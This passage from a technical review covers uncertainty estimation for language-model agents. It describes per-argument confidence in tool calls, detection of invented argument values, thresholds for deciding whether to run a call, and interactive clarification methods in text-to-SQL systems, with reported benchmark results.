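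The stated confidence in actions was unreliable too. With GPT-5.1, it consistently exceeded the success rate, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all models and benchmarks, including three without added vagueness, average task success fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two. Matsnev suggests that the extra assessment uses up reasoning that the task needs, but a difference of 1.6 points over roughly 2,500 tasks per method could also be due to chance. Matsnev expects training to work better than prompting, and cites SAGE-Agent, a system whose developers also claim to separate the two kinds of doubt.

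### Evidence from outside the output

No method can identify the cause from the 0.60 alone, because a calendar with two Alexes and a model that confuses Alex with Alice can both produce it. The system needs other evidence, which it could get by comparing the request directly with the data. Wang and colleagues' detector does this without using a query's probabilities. It reads the question and the table, then labels each word as clear, ambiguous or unanswerable.

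To train the detector, the researchers altered tables from existing datasets. For example, deleting the Score column makes "What is the score?" unanswerable, and replacing it with Our Score and Opponent Score makes the question ambiguous. On real questions from the commercial product, the detector correctly labelled 75.2% of ambiguous words and 70.2% of unanswerable ones. It had more trouble finding the exact words than noticing that something was wrong. In a sample of its errors on the artificial data, 55% involved marking too many or too few words, and only 25% involved missing a problem or reporting one that didn't exist.

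A system could also change the request and measure how the model's uncertainty changes. Matsnev describes an existing method, input clarification ensembling, that generates several clarified versions of a request and compares the model's answers to them. Suppose the model initially splits 0.60 to 0.40 between Alex Chen and Alex Kim, an entropy of 0.67. If the request names Alex Chen in full, the split might become 0.98 to 0.02, an entropy of 0.10, and naming Alex Kim might reverse that split. Most of the uncertainty then came from the request. If the entropy had stayed near 0.67, the model would be the more likely cause.

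This test can mistake a clear request for an ambiguous one, or miss an ambiguity. Writing "Alex Chen" in full might also keep the model from confusing him with Alice Chan, and the test would then attribute the model's error to the wording of the request. If the model doesn't generate Alex Kim as a candidate, it won't write a version of the request that names him. A calendar search would still find him, so an agent that can run one should do so before relying on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

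## Uncertain arguments in agents' tool calls

Researchers developed most confidence measures for models that answer one question at a time. An agent may make dozens of tool calls for a single request, including some that send messages or delete files. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 papers on confidence in language models and agents, and hardly any of those about agents date from before 2024. Most studies of tool calls give the whole call one score, but a few from 2026 look at individual arguments. An agent needs this detail to ask the user about an uncertain argument, such as "Alex", without also asking about one it is sure of, such as "Friday".

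### Where the values come from

A text-to-SQL system can check each table and column name against a schema, but many tool-call arguments have no fixed list to check against. The body of an email is free text, and an identifier may appear only in the result of an earlier call. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cloud networking. To list the virtual switches in a private network, an agent first calls `DescribeVpcs`, finds the right `VpcId` in the result, and copies it into a call to `DescribeVSwitches`. The first call's result often has dozens of fields in several layers, and models frequently pick the wrong one.

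A schema marks some parameters as required, but whether a call needs a parameter can depend on the value of another argument. In one of these networking tools, a call needs `NextHopId` only if `NextHopType` is "RouterInterface". Developers usually put such rules in a parameter's description, where ordinary validation software can't enforce them.

Token probabilities, one source of evidence about a model's confidence, are unavailable from many leading models. These included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro when Goh and Mueller (2026) tested them for *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*. Reasoning written before a tool call may also make the call's tokens look nearly certain. Ma and colleagues found this effect in answers to mathematics problems, and *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B on two sets of reasoning problems. In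 Mao's results, the final tokens had calibration errors of 19 and 21 (multiplied by 100), compared with 14 and 13 for an average over tokens. Neither study measured the effect in tool calls.

When an agent's tool call is wrong, most of its arguments are often still correct. Yu and colleagues built ParamBench, a set of 1,022 calls to 81 networking tools, and trained Qwen3-8B to fill in the arguments. On tools that weren't in its training data, the model got every argument right in 33.1% of calls. But its F1 for individual fields, which counts correct fields even when others in the call are wrong, was 79.8%.

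### Four failures

The examples below use an imaginary calendar agent.

| Failure | Example | Signal most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | The user names no day, and the call contains Friday's date | Tracing the value to its source; internal activations |
| Wrong value copied from context | A search returns two meetings, and the call contains the wrong one's id | Tracing the value to the exact record; token probabilities |
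| Wrong default | The call has `notify=true`, but the user wanted no email | The user's past choices, if the agent has them |
| Wrong tool | The agent cancels the meeting instead of moving it | Comparing the tool's description with the request; internal activations |

When a request lacks a required value, *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, allows the agent to ask for it, infer it correctly from the context, or explain what is missing. It counts going ahead blindly as a failure. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, are stricter about guesses. They count a value as invented if the user never supplied it, explicitly or implicitly, even if the guess is right.

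A wrong default is harder to define, because the user hasn't said anything about the parameter. In one benchmark, a history tool takes an optional list of event types and returns every type if the call omits it. If a user asks for the main events of a century and the model fills in "War", the tool returns a list of battles with no sign that other events are missing. None of the studies described here tests wrong defaults separately.

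### Checking the schema and the source

Schema checks catch very few of these failures. Yu and colleagues found that only 2.1% of failed calls from seven leading models broke the schema. Marking a parameter as required doesn't help much either, because models tend to guess a missing value. In Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's experiments, models omitted parameters in fewer than 0.2% of runs.

Tracing each value to its source is more promising. *UniACE* has a judge model check whether the user explicitly stated each argument. This would expose a date that appears nowhere in the conversation. A text search would be too strict, because the user might type "Friday" when the call contains "2026-12-11". Matching the two requires a model or a rule for converting dates.

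A value can also have a source and still be wrong. If a search returns the meetings of both Alexes, both ids are in the context, and a check that only looks for the id will accept either. The agent has to record which meeting the id came from and compare that meeting with the request. With free text, the check may instead reject acceptable values because they have no source. When a user asks for an email about a topic, the agent has to write a subject and body the user never dictated. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's detector flags such text as invented, although they note that human judges might accept it.

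### Scores for whole calls

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, compared ways of scoring a whole call. They tested eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used collection of requests, tools and correct calls. The last column of the table adds requests for which the model made a call even though the available tool couldn't satisfy them.

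| Score for the whole call | AUC, answerable requests | AUC, with impossible requests |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 76% | 78% |
| Geometric mean | 71% | 77% |
| Minimum | 72% | 74% |
| Disagreement among ten samples | 74% | 74% |
| Self-check by the same model | 68% | 71% |
| Length of the call | 61% | 49% |

The product did best, as it did for SQL in Ramachandran and Sarawagi's comparison. Sampling ten calls took much more computation and did slightly worse, even after Ye and colleagues grouped calls that differed only in argument order. One reason is that models write calls with little variation. The average token probability was 0.97 in tool calls, compared with 0.71 in answers to factual questions.

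In one example, Qwen2.5-7B looked up the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss* and added the argument `year=1882`. The tool has no such parameter, so a strict schema check would have rejected the call. All the sampled calls repeated the mistake, so they showed no disagreement. The token `year` had a slightly reduced probability and was one of fewer than five tokens in the response with any visible uncertainty. This uncertainty could therefore have helped locate the error, but Ye and colleagues tested the scores only on whole calls.

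They also tried leaving out tokens that the format dictates, such as equals signs, which removed a little under half of the tokens. This hardly changed the ranking but reduced the product's calibration error from 14.7 to 9.1. Declining the 30% of calls with the lowest scores then raised accuracy from 79% to 86% on the hardest group of answerable requests, which needed several calls and came with some irrelevant tools.

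Internal activations offer another source of evidence. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) used them to detect faulty calls with up to 86.4% accuracy in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) developed model-internal confidence estimation (MICE). A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally produces its output from the last one. MICE produces a rough draft of the call from each earlier layer and measures how similar each draft is to the final version, on the premise that a call that emerges gradually deserves more trust than one that changes sharply in the last few layers. A small classifier combines these similarities with the product of the token probabilities.

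With Llama 3 8B, MICE reduced the calibration error from 18.4 to 4.0, but simply rescaling the raw probability reduced it to 4.1. MICE was more useful for deciding which calls to run. Subramani and colleagues gave the agent 1 point for running a correct call, 0 for running nothing and −c for running a wrong call. If p is the chance that the call is right, running it has a positive expected value when

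p × 1 − (1 − p) × c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong call does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should run any call whose estimated probability of being correct is above 0.5. If a wrong call does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 0.9. The right threshold therefore depends on the tool. In one of the researchers' examples, a wrong answer about how many grand slams Serena Williams has won merely misinforms the user. In another, a request to delete `slash.txt` becomes a command to delete the entire file system.

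| Confidence used, Llama 3 8B | Average points, c = 1 | Average points, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| Rescaled probability | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| MICE | 0.100 | 0.024 |

With the higher penalty for wrong calls, an agent that trusted the raw probability did much worse than one that never acted. MICE beat never acting by only 0.024 points per request, so even with the best confidence score, the agent declined most of its useful calls.

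### Scores for single arguments

Yu and colleagues predict whether an argument will be right before the model writes it. Just before each value, they take the hidden state from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and compute

r = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of numbers in the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and r is the predicted probability that the value will be right. They learn the weights from sampled values that they have compared with the correct answers. This probe had an AUC of 98.6% for individual arguments, against 91.4% for token probabilities.

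Those results come from the domain in which they trained the probe. Its accuracy drops with a different dataset, model or sampling temperature, so a developer would need a labelled set of calls for each new group of tools. With such a set, the probe can also repair calls. Yu and colleagues sampled several calls for each request and combined the highest-scoring value for each argument into one call. With an untrained Qwen3-14B, the share of exactly correct calls was 7.5 percentage points higher than when they used the model's single most likely call.

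Vijayvargiya and Lokesh focus on argument values that the model invents. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to run alongside an unchanged Qwen3-4B. When the model finishes a call, the adapter outputs a verdict such as "ok", "wrong_tool" or "ungrounded: date".

The training labels come from conversations with a simulated user who reveals a goal bit by bit. Suppose the goal is a flight from Melbourne to Sydney on 26 March 2027, and the user begins with "I want to fly to Sydney". A hidden checklist marks the destination as given and the departure city and date as withheld. If the agent books a flight now, any departure city or date in the call counts as invented. These automatic labels matched a human's judgment 89% of the time, and a person corrected the labels used for testing.

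The next table shows how well each method detected calls that contained an invented value, measured by AUC for whole calls. The familiar tasks resemble the training tasks but use new tools, and the unfamiliar ones come from a separate collection of real tools.

| Method, with Qwen3-4B | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 67.4% | 48.5% |
| Disagreement among samples | 63.9% | 46.0% |
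| Probe on the unchanged model | 78.2% | 61.6% |
| Separate judge model, trained on the same labels | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| Adapter | 96.6% | 92.5% |

On the familiar tasks, the adapter also named exactly the right argument more than 80% of the time, which is the study's only result for individual arguments. But if the developer allows false alarms on only 1% of sound calls, the adapter catches 38.7% of the invented values. With a second model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, its AUC fell from 92.6% on familiar tasks to 64.9% on unfamiliar ones.

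Token probabilities did far better in Yu and colleagues' study than in this one, probably in part because the errors were of a different kind. In ParamBench, the request or an earlier result contains the information needed for the right value, so a wrong value is often one of several candidates, and the token probabilities may reflect that uncertainty. An invented date has no correct candidate competing with it, and any plausible date completes the call. Yu and colleagues also sampled values at random to train and test their probe. Random sampling causes some errors by picking an unlikely token, and token probabilities detect those easily.

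The signal appears at the same point in both studies. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh stopped the model at several points in calls that would later contain an invented value. The adapter gave "ungrounded" a probability of about 20% before the call began and 16% after the tool's name. The probability rose to 95% once the model had written the name of the parameter whose value it was about to invent. An agent could therefore stop and ask before it makes up the value. The adapter sometimes misses partly supported values, such as a full date and time when the user said only "2 PM".

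When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh blocked suspicious calls, the agent also recovered more often if the error message named the invented argument. On familiar tasks, it recovered after 37.0% of these specific messages and 23.9% of general ones. After general messages, it often kept guessing new values, sometimes for the wrong argument. The same adapter detected the errors in both conditions, so the gain came from telling the agent which argument was at fault.

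### Scoring fields from the outside

These probes and adapters need access to a model's internal activations, which companies don't provide for their leading models. Goh and Mueller, of the company Cleanlab, instead send the finished output to a second model. Their system, CONSTRUCT, scores data that a model has extracted from a document. Like a tool call, this data consists of named fields with values that must fit a schema.

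CONSTRUCT sends the second model five parallel requests with different instructions. Depending on the instructions, the model scores the whole output, scores every field, or lists suspicious fields and then gives an overall score. In the last case, each listed field gets 0.1 and every other field gets 0.9. CONSTRUCT then averages the scores for each field.

In one example, a model extracted an invoice's date as 2024-02-31 instead of February 12, 2024, and its total as 1530.50 instead of $1,530.00. CONSTRUCT gave these two fields scores of 0.03 and 0.16, and gave the correct vendor and currency 0.99 and 0.98. CONSTRUCT's score for the whole output is based partly on the harmonic mean of the field scores, which is the number of fields divided by the sum of 1/score. Here the harmonic mean would be about 0.10, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary average.

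Scores for individual fields matter more as outputs get longer. When GPT-5 extracted personal information into 56 fields, 97.9% of the fields were correct, but only 46% of the outputs were entirely correct. If the errors had been independent, about 30% of the outputs would have been entirely correct (0.979⁵⁶), so the errors cluster in difficult documents.

In Goh and Mueller's tests, CONSTRUCT was consistently better at ranking wrong fields than either a single request for all the scores or a separate request for each field. Their second model, GPT-4.1-mini, was weaker than some of the models whose outputs it checked. Invoices suit this method because the right answer is on the page. With an invented argument, the second model has nothing to compare the value with, so it has to detect that the source is missing.

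### Noticing that a value is missing

An agent that notices the gap before writing the call doesn't need a detector afterwards. *When2Call* (2025) tests this with four choices: answer directly, call a tool, ask a follow-up question, or admit that the request is impossible. Every request needs a tool, so a direct answer is always made up. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, report these results:

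| Model | Right choice | Tool hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 69.4% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.3% | 83.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 23.9% | 24.0% |

The hallucination rate measures unsupported tool calls. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen did much better than the 235-billion-parameter one, so size doesn't guarantee good judgment. MiniMax-M2.5, a 2026 model, scored about as well as random guessing, but this may reflect how it handles the test's format more than its judgment. The accuracy figures combine all types of request, so they don't show how often a model asked when a value was missing.

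Training can improve these choices while making the remaining errors harder to detect. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B-Thinking for choosing correctly, its accuracy rose to 72.5%, but the share of its wrong decisions made with low uncertainty also rose, from 34.5% to 70.2%. When they made the reward also depend on the model being less certain of wrong choices than of right ones, accuracy rose to 80.8%, and wrong decisions were again easier to tell from right ones.

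Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ASKTOACT*, test missing values more directly. They remove some details from complete requests, so "order fried chicken on Uber Eats" might become "order some food on Uber Eats". The original request supplies the correct answer. They train Qwen2.5-7B on such requests, including conversations in which the assistant asks a bad question and then corrects itself. In one example, a user wants the nearest McDonald's and the assistant asks whether it should have a drive-through, but the tool needs the user's latitude and longitude.

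Even after training for this task, the model recovered just over 57% of the missing details. It chose the right tool more than 81% of the time and filled in the parameters correctly more than 68% of the time.

Missing values can also make it harder to choose a tool. *Disambiguation-Centric Finetuning Makes Enterprise Tool-Calling LLMs More Realistic and Less Risky* (Hathidara, Yu and Schreiber, 2025) introduces DiaFORGE, which trains models on conversations where several business tools are nearly identical and the user leaves out required details. The trained models' success rate was 27 percentage points above GPT-4o's and 49 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, though both of those models are now old. Success required both a suitable tool and adequate arguments, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

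BFCL includes conversations that withhold a required parameter, but Zhou and colleagues report only a combined score for all its multi-turn tasks. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 52.0% and Qwen3-235B scored 50.1%. A model could get a score like these by handling complete requests well but overlooking most of the missing parameters.

Newer models still have trouble knowing when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks that lacked necessary information. When given all the information, the models solved 86–91% of the SQL tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask a person, the best model solved 38%. On software engineering tasks, the models solved 64–88% with full information, but the best model solved only 12% when it had to decide whether to ask. These tasks involve more than missing arguments,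 but the models could solve most of them when they had the necessary information.

### How a wrong argument spreads

Suppose the calendar has meetings with Alex Chen and Alex Kim, and the user means Kim. The agent has to find the meeting with one tool and move it with another:

```
find_meeting(attendee="Alex Chen")
    returns {"id": "evt_417", "title": "Budget review"}

move_meeting(id="evt_417", date="2026-12-11", time="15:00")
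```

In the first call, the attendee has a confidence of 0.60. The search succeeds because Chen's meeting exists. In the second call, the agent copies `evt_417` exactly, and the id might have a confidence of 0.99. That is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the agent copied the id correctly. But the chance that the id identifies the meeting the user wants is only 0.60 × 0.99, or about 0.59.

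Checking the second call alone would miss the problem, because the id is valid, has a clear source, and would appear in every repeated sample. The agent therefore needs to record where each value came from and pass on any doubt along with the value. It would then ask "Which Alex do you mean?", which the user can answer, instead of asking whether `evt_417` is the right id.

Mao proposes a formula for carrying confidence from one step to the next:

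new confidence = δ × current score + (1 − δ) × previous confidence × γ

δ is the weight on the current step, and γ is a discount factor that shrinks when a tool's result contradicts what the agent expected. In the meeting example, the search succeeded as expected, so γ might be 0.95. With δ at 0.5, the result is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.78. This is better than 0.99 but well above 0.59, because the formula averages the two steps even though both have to be right. Mao hasn't yet tested the formula on tool calls.

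Some methods leave out uncertainty about the call itself. In *Tools in the Loop*, Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025) estimate the uncertainty of an agent's final answer by adding the uncertainty of the tool's result to the uncertainty of the answer given that result. They assume that the request contains everything needed for the call. If the request names only "Alex" and two people have that name, a reliable tool can return an unambiguous result about the wrong person, and both uncertainties will be small.

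As with the tokens of a program, well-calibrated confidence in each step doesn't determine how often a whole task succeeds, because that also depends on whether errors in different steps tend to occur in the same runs. Lin and colleagues point out that researchers usually judge each step separately, which makes the problem worse. For example, copying `evt_417` counts as correct even though it moves the wrong meeting.

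They also measured confidence in real runs of up to 50 steps with four models. The agents' own confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Agents became overconfident late in some runs, but averages over all the steps didn't show this.

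## Asking about one part and revising the rest

Once an agent finds a doubtful part of an action, it can ask the user about that part and keep the rest. It then has to fit the reply into the action, which may mean changing parts it never asked about. Text-to-SQL researchers developed most of the methods for this between 2018 and 2023, using parsers much weaker than today's models.

### A parser that stops to ask

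*Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2019) describes MISP, a framework that makes an ordinary parser interactive without retraining it. The parser must build its query one component at a time and give each component a probability. When a component looks doubtful, MISP pauses the parser and asks the user about it.

Take the question about how many Canadian football teams are from York College. With imaginary probabilities and a threshold of 0.8, the process could go like this:

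1. The parser chooses the column CFL Team (0.97) and the operator COUNT (0.93). Both are above the threshold, so it continues.
2. For the condition, it chooses the column Player (0.55). MISP stores the partial query up to this point as its current state.
3. Because 0.55 is below the threshold, MISP puts the column name into a template and asks, "Does the system need to consider any conditions about Player?"
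4. The user answers no. MISP forbids Player in this position, and the parser moves to its next choice, College.
5. The parser continues from College, adds the equals sign and the value 'York', and finishes the query.

If the user had answered yes, the parser would have kept Player and continued. In the experiments, MISP offers at most three alternatives for each component. If the user rejects all three, MISP goes back to the original, even though the user has already said it is wrong. An agent built today would do better to ask an open question or abstain at that point.

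Yao and colleagues also tested a second way of choosing what to ask about, which runs the parser ten times with dropout and asks about a component if its probability varies too much between runs. Dong and colleagues had used dropout to measure model uncertainty. On WikiSQL, more of the dropout method's questions were unnecessary. With the SQLova parser and about 0.49 questions per query, 50.4% of its questions were about components that were already right, compared with 28.9% for the simple threshold.

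### Why one answer can change other parts

A parser chooses each component based on the ones before it, so correcting one can make later ones wrong. Suppose a user asks for members older than 18. If the parser picks the column `age`, the condition should be `age > 18`. If the user rejects that column and the parser switches to `birth_year`, the condition in 2026 should be roughly `birth_year < 2008`. The user answered a question only about the column, but the operator and the value must change too.

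MISP handles this case well because it asks before the parser has written the operator and the value. But it checks only the latest component, so it doesn't revise earlier ones, even if a reply implies that one of them was wrong.

When a user corrects one value in a tool call, the parts that depend on it may be scattered through the call. If the user says the meeting is with Alex Kim, not Alex Chen, the agent has to search the calendar again, replace the meeting's id, and replace any email address it had filled in for Alex Chen. The date and time can stay. An agent that recorded where each value came from can work out which ones to replace. Regenerating the whole call could introduce a mistake in a part that was right.

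### Results with a simulated user

Yao and colleagues first tested MISP with a simulated user, a script that answers yes or no by checking the reference query. The table shows execution accuracy on WikiSQL with two parsers, the older SQLNet and the stronger SQLova. The last two rows come from versions that ask about every component.

| When MISP asks | SQLNet: accuracy | SQLNet: questions per query | SQLova: accuracy | SQLova: questions per query |
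|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68.1% | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Probability below 0.8 | 77.9% | 1.104 | 91.4% | 0.488 |
| Probability below 0.95 | 82.4% | 1.713 | 93.9% | 0.773 |
| Always, up to 3 alternatives | 90.0% | 7.052 | 97.4% | 6.515 |
| Always, up to 10 alternatives | 94.8% | 7.445 | 99.1% | 6.591 |

With SQLova, asking an average of 0.773 questions per query raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. Asking about everything took almost six more questions per query and added only 5.2 points.

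MISP also did better than *DialSQL* (Gur, Yavuz and colleagues, 2018), an earlier system for the same task. DialSQL looks for errors with a separate neural network instead of using the parser's probabilities. The network reads the finished query, predicts what kind of error it contains, marks where the error starts and ends, and proposes replacements. In one example, the user asks which countries joined NATO before 2004, and the parser writes a query that counts the countries that joined in 2004. DialSQL asks whether the user wants the total number of results. When the user says no, it offers a choice between an average and all the results. It then asks about the date in the same way.

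DialSQL raised SQLNet's query-match accuracy, a form of exact match, from 61.3% to 69.0% with 2.4 questions per query. MISP reached 72.9% with 1.104 questions per query. DialSQL's code wasn't public, so Yao and colleagues compared MISP with the published figures. One reason for the difference may be that the parser's own probabilities are informative. Another may be that Gur and colleagues made DialSQL's training data by randomly altering correct queries, while real parsers' mistakes aren't random.

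On Spider, where queries are more complex, the base parser was right only 19.0% of the time. With the 0.95 threshold, MISP raised this to 30.0% and asked 3.9 questions per query. The threshold was good at finding errors, since only 12.8% of the questions were about components that were already right. But around 60% were about errors that the questions couldn't repair, so only about a quarter of the questions could have led to a correction.

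Yao and colleagues give two causes. Sometimes the right choice was too far down the parser's list for MISP to reach it, and sometimes an earlier mistake had made the question pointless. If the column in a condition is wrong, no operator or value can make the condition right. Even when MISP asked about every component and offered up to ten alternatives, accuracy reached only 52.2%. A system therefore needs to determine whether it has a plausible replacement for a component, as well as whether the component is doubtful.

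### Results with real users

For the human study, Yao and colleagues sampled 100 examples for each parser. Three graduate students who knew only basic SQL worked through every example, and the researchers averaged their results. The students saw the original question and the column names, but not the tables' contents. The figures are execution accuracy for SQLNet and SQLova, and exact match for SyntaxSQLNet, the Spider parser.

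| Parser | No questions | Simulated user | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLNet | 66.0% | 81.0% | 71.7% |
| SQLova | 89.0% | 95.0% | 88.0% |
| SyntaxSQLNet | 18.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% |

With the two weaker parsers, real users produced less than half the improvement that the simulation predicted. With SQLova, accuracy fell by one point (three answers out of 300), but query-match accuracy rose from 83.0% to 83.7%, so the questions probably neither helped nor hurt overall.

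The students mainly struggled to work out what somebody else had meant. One WikiSQL question reads "name the city for kanjiža". To answer MISP's questions about it, a person has to know that Kanjiža belongs in the column Urban Settlement, which isn't obvious without seeing the table. Yao and colleagues found that in 80% of the cases where a student and the simulated user chose differently, the question was ambiguous or the reference query was wrong. A strong parser makes this problem worse, because the questions it still gets wrong are often hard for people too.

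To check this explanation, the researchers repeated the SQLova test after showing the students the table's contents and the reference query. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the simulated 95.0%. So the students could answer MISP's questions accurately when they knew what the request meant. But they had also seen the correct query, which real users wouldn't have, so 93.7% probably overstates how accurate real users would be.

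People asking about their own data know what they want, unlike these students and those in the Reliable Text-to-SQL study, though they may not know which column holds it. Yao and colleagues suggest asking participants to write their own questions after seeing only a few rows of a table, which would give them a real intention without revealing too much.

A simulated user also repeats any mistakes in the reference query. If the reference uses the wrong column, the script steers the parser towards that column and the test counts the result as correct. A real user who gave the right answer would lower the score. Part of the gap between simulated and real users therefore comes from faulty references.

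Many newer tests use a language model as the simulated user. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) gives this model a clear version of the request, which it uses to answer the system's questions. Its instructions forbid revealing any of the reference SQL and promise a $10,000 bonus for following the rules. Such a user can reply in ordinary sentences and decline out-of-scope questions, but it still starts with a complete and settled intention.

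Simulators can also introduce errors. Liu and Erdelt (2026), in *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity*, investigated why a system seemed to miss ambiguities that involved hidden background knowledge. They traced the problem to BIRD-Interact, a benchmark for text-to-SQL conversations, whose simulated user could give each question only one label. Much of the apparent weakness disappeared when several labels were allowed.

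### Ways of asking

The table shows four ways to ask about the meeting with Alex.

| Form | In the meeting example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Is the meeting with Alex Chen?" | A "no" leaves every other candidate open |
| List of alternatives | "Is it with Alex Chen or Alex Kim?" | The right person may not be on the list |
| Free text | "What should I change?" | The agent has to work out which part the reply refers to |
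| Editable explanation | Numbered steps, starting with "Find the meeting with Alex Chen" | The user has to find the wrong step |

Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to answer but can take several turns. Suppose there are three Alexes, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Asking about them in that order takes one question 60% of the time and two otherwise, since two rejections leave only one person. That is an average of 1.4 questions. Asking the user to choose from a list takes only one question, as long as the list includes the right person.

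Neither form helps much if the agent has misjudged which part is wrong. Free text lets the user point out any error, including something the query leaves out. Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020), in *Speak to your Parser*, studied this with SPLASH, a dataset of 9,314 corrections to wrong queries for Spider questions. The people who wrote the corrections didn't need to know SQL. They saw the question, some of the data and a step-by-step explanation of the query in plain English, then wrote a reply of up to about 15 words, such as "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations".

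People were good at judging queries from these explanations. They recognised 96.4% of the correct queries that the researchers had mixed in. They also accepted 279 queries that didn't match the reference, and were correct in 95.5% of these cases, according to a manual check. But each example took them six minutes on average, far longer than a yes-or-no question should take.

More than 78% of the wrong queries were within three edits of the reference, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one continuous stretch of the query. About 68% of the edits involved a single token, and 89% of those changed the name of a table or column. A question about one component could fix many of these errors. However, 31% of all edits were insertions, and asking whether an existing component is right can't add a missing one. DialSQL has a separate type of question about whether the query needs another condition.

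The parsers had much more trouble interpreting the corrections than people had writing them. The best model produced the right query 25.1% of the time, while Elgohary and colleagues estimated that a person could do so 81.5% of the time. Language models have improved greatly since 2020, so this gap is probably much smaller now.

A free-text reply doesn't always make clear which part of the query it refers to. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents STEPS, a system that avoids this problem by letting the user edit an explanation of the query. STEPS describes each clause in one sentence, in the order the database runs them, so the sentence the user edits identifies the clause to change. It uses fixed rules for simple edits, such as replacing a column name, and a small trained model to rewrite the clause for more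 complex ones.

STEPS changes the other clauses only if the edit creates a conflict that its rules can resolve. For example, if the new clause uses a table that the query doesn't include, STEPS adds a join. This protects the parts that were right. But if an edit changes what another clause should mean without creating such a conflict, the user has to notice this and edit the step for that clause too.

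With a simulated user on Spider, STEPS raised exact-match accuracy from 57.6% to 97.9%. MISP reached 64.4% with the same base parser. DIY, which lets users replace parts of a query from drop-down menus, reached 64.7%, and NL-EDIT, which takes free-text corrections, reached 66.6%. The comparison favours STEPS because its simulated user supplies far more information. That user finds every wrong clause, takes the correct clause from the reference query, and enters a paraphrased description of it, whereas MISP's can only answer yes or no. The 97.9% therefore mostly measures how well STEPS turns a correct description into SQL.

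The study with real users is better evidence. Tian and colleagues had 24 people use STEPS, DIY and MISP for the same amount of time. With STEPS, they completed almost twice as many tasks correctly as with DIY and almost four times as many as with MISP. They also reported more confidence and less mental effort. Tian and colleagues couldn't get NL-EDIT to run, so the study doesn't compare editing to free text.

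Some agents may not need to show an editable explanation. An explanation helps with Spider queries because they can contain several errors, and a person who sees the whole query may find one that the system didn't flag. But a call to move a meeting has four arguments and perhaps one uncertain name, so answering "Alex Chen or Alex Kim?" is quicker than checking a set of steps.

### Replies that settle only part of the question

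Real users often give incomplete corrections. Elgohary and colleagues examined 200 of the corrections in SPLASH and found that 81.5% fully described how to fix the query, 13.5% described only part of the fix, and 5.0% just restated the original question. In one case, the user wanted the names of races held between 2009 and 2011, but the parser searched a table of racing circuits for latitudes between 2009 and 2011 and returned their countries. The user replied, "You should use races table." The user didn't mention the returned column or the condition, but both also had to change. Incomplete corrections came mostly when the query was badly wrong, so a system is likely to get less complete corrections for its worst errors.

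*CLARITY* (Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for conversational text-to-SQL, tests how parsers handle partial replies, according to Liang and colleagues. Liang and colleagues' system, AskWise, combines several replies by keeping a set of possible interpretations and removing those that conflict with what the user has said so far. If there are three Alexes and the user says "not Chen", two remain and the agent can ask again.

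This method depends on every reply being true and on the right interpretation being in the set from the start. A single mistaken reply removes the right interpretation for good. In the tests of AskWise, the simulated user always answers truthfully, and Liang and colleagues say that measuring the reliability of real replies requires a user study. An agent could reduce the risk by showing the revised action before running it, so the user has a chance to catch the mistake.

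The second condition, that the set includes the right interpretation, often fails. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CircleClar, a method that involves no user. A model lists possible answers to an ambiguous request and writes a clarified version of the request for each one. It then answers each clarified version several times. CircleClar keeps an answer if it comes back at least 60% of the time.

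Tang and colleagues tested CircleClar on 96 ambiguous text-to-SQL requests from *AMBROSIA*. They first gave each model the benchmark's own clarified wording to see which readings it could handle, then checked how many of those readings CircleClar found without that wording. It found an average of 54% with GPT-5.5 and 68% with GPT-5.4-mini, and only about 60% of the answers it kept were correct. Checking for consistency didn't help GPT-5.5, the stronger model, overall. It scored slightly better when it listed the possible answers once.

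These models could therefore often write the right query for an interpretation they wouldn't have suggested. If an agent offers only its own alternatives, the user's meaning may be missing from the list even though the agent could act on it. Adding "or something else?" lets the user supply it.

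## Choosing which part to ask about

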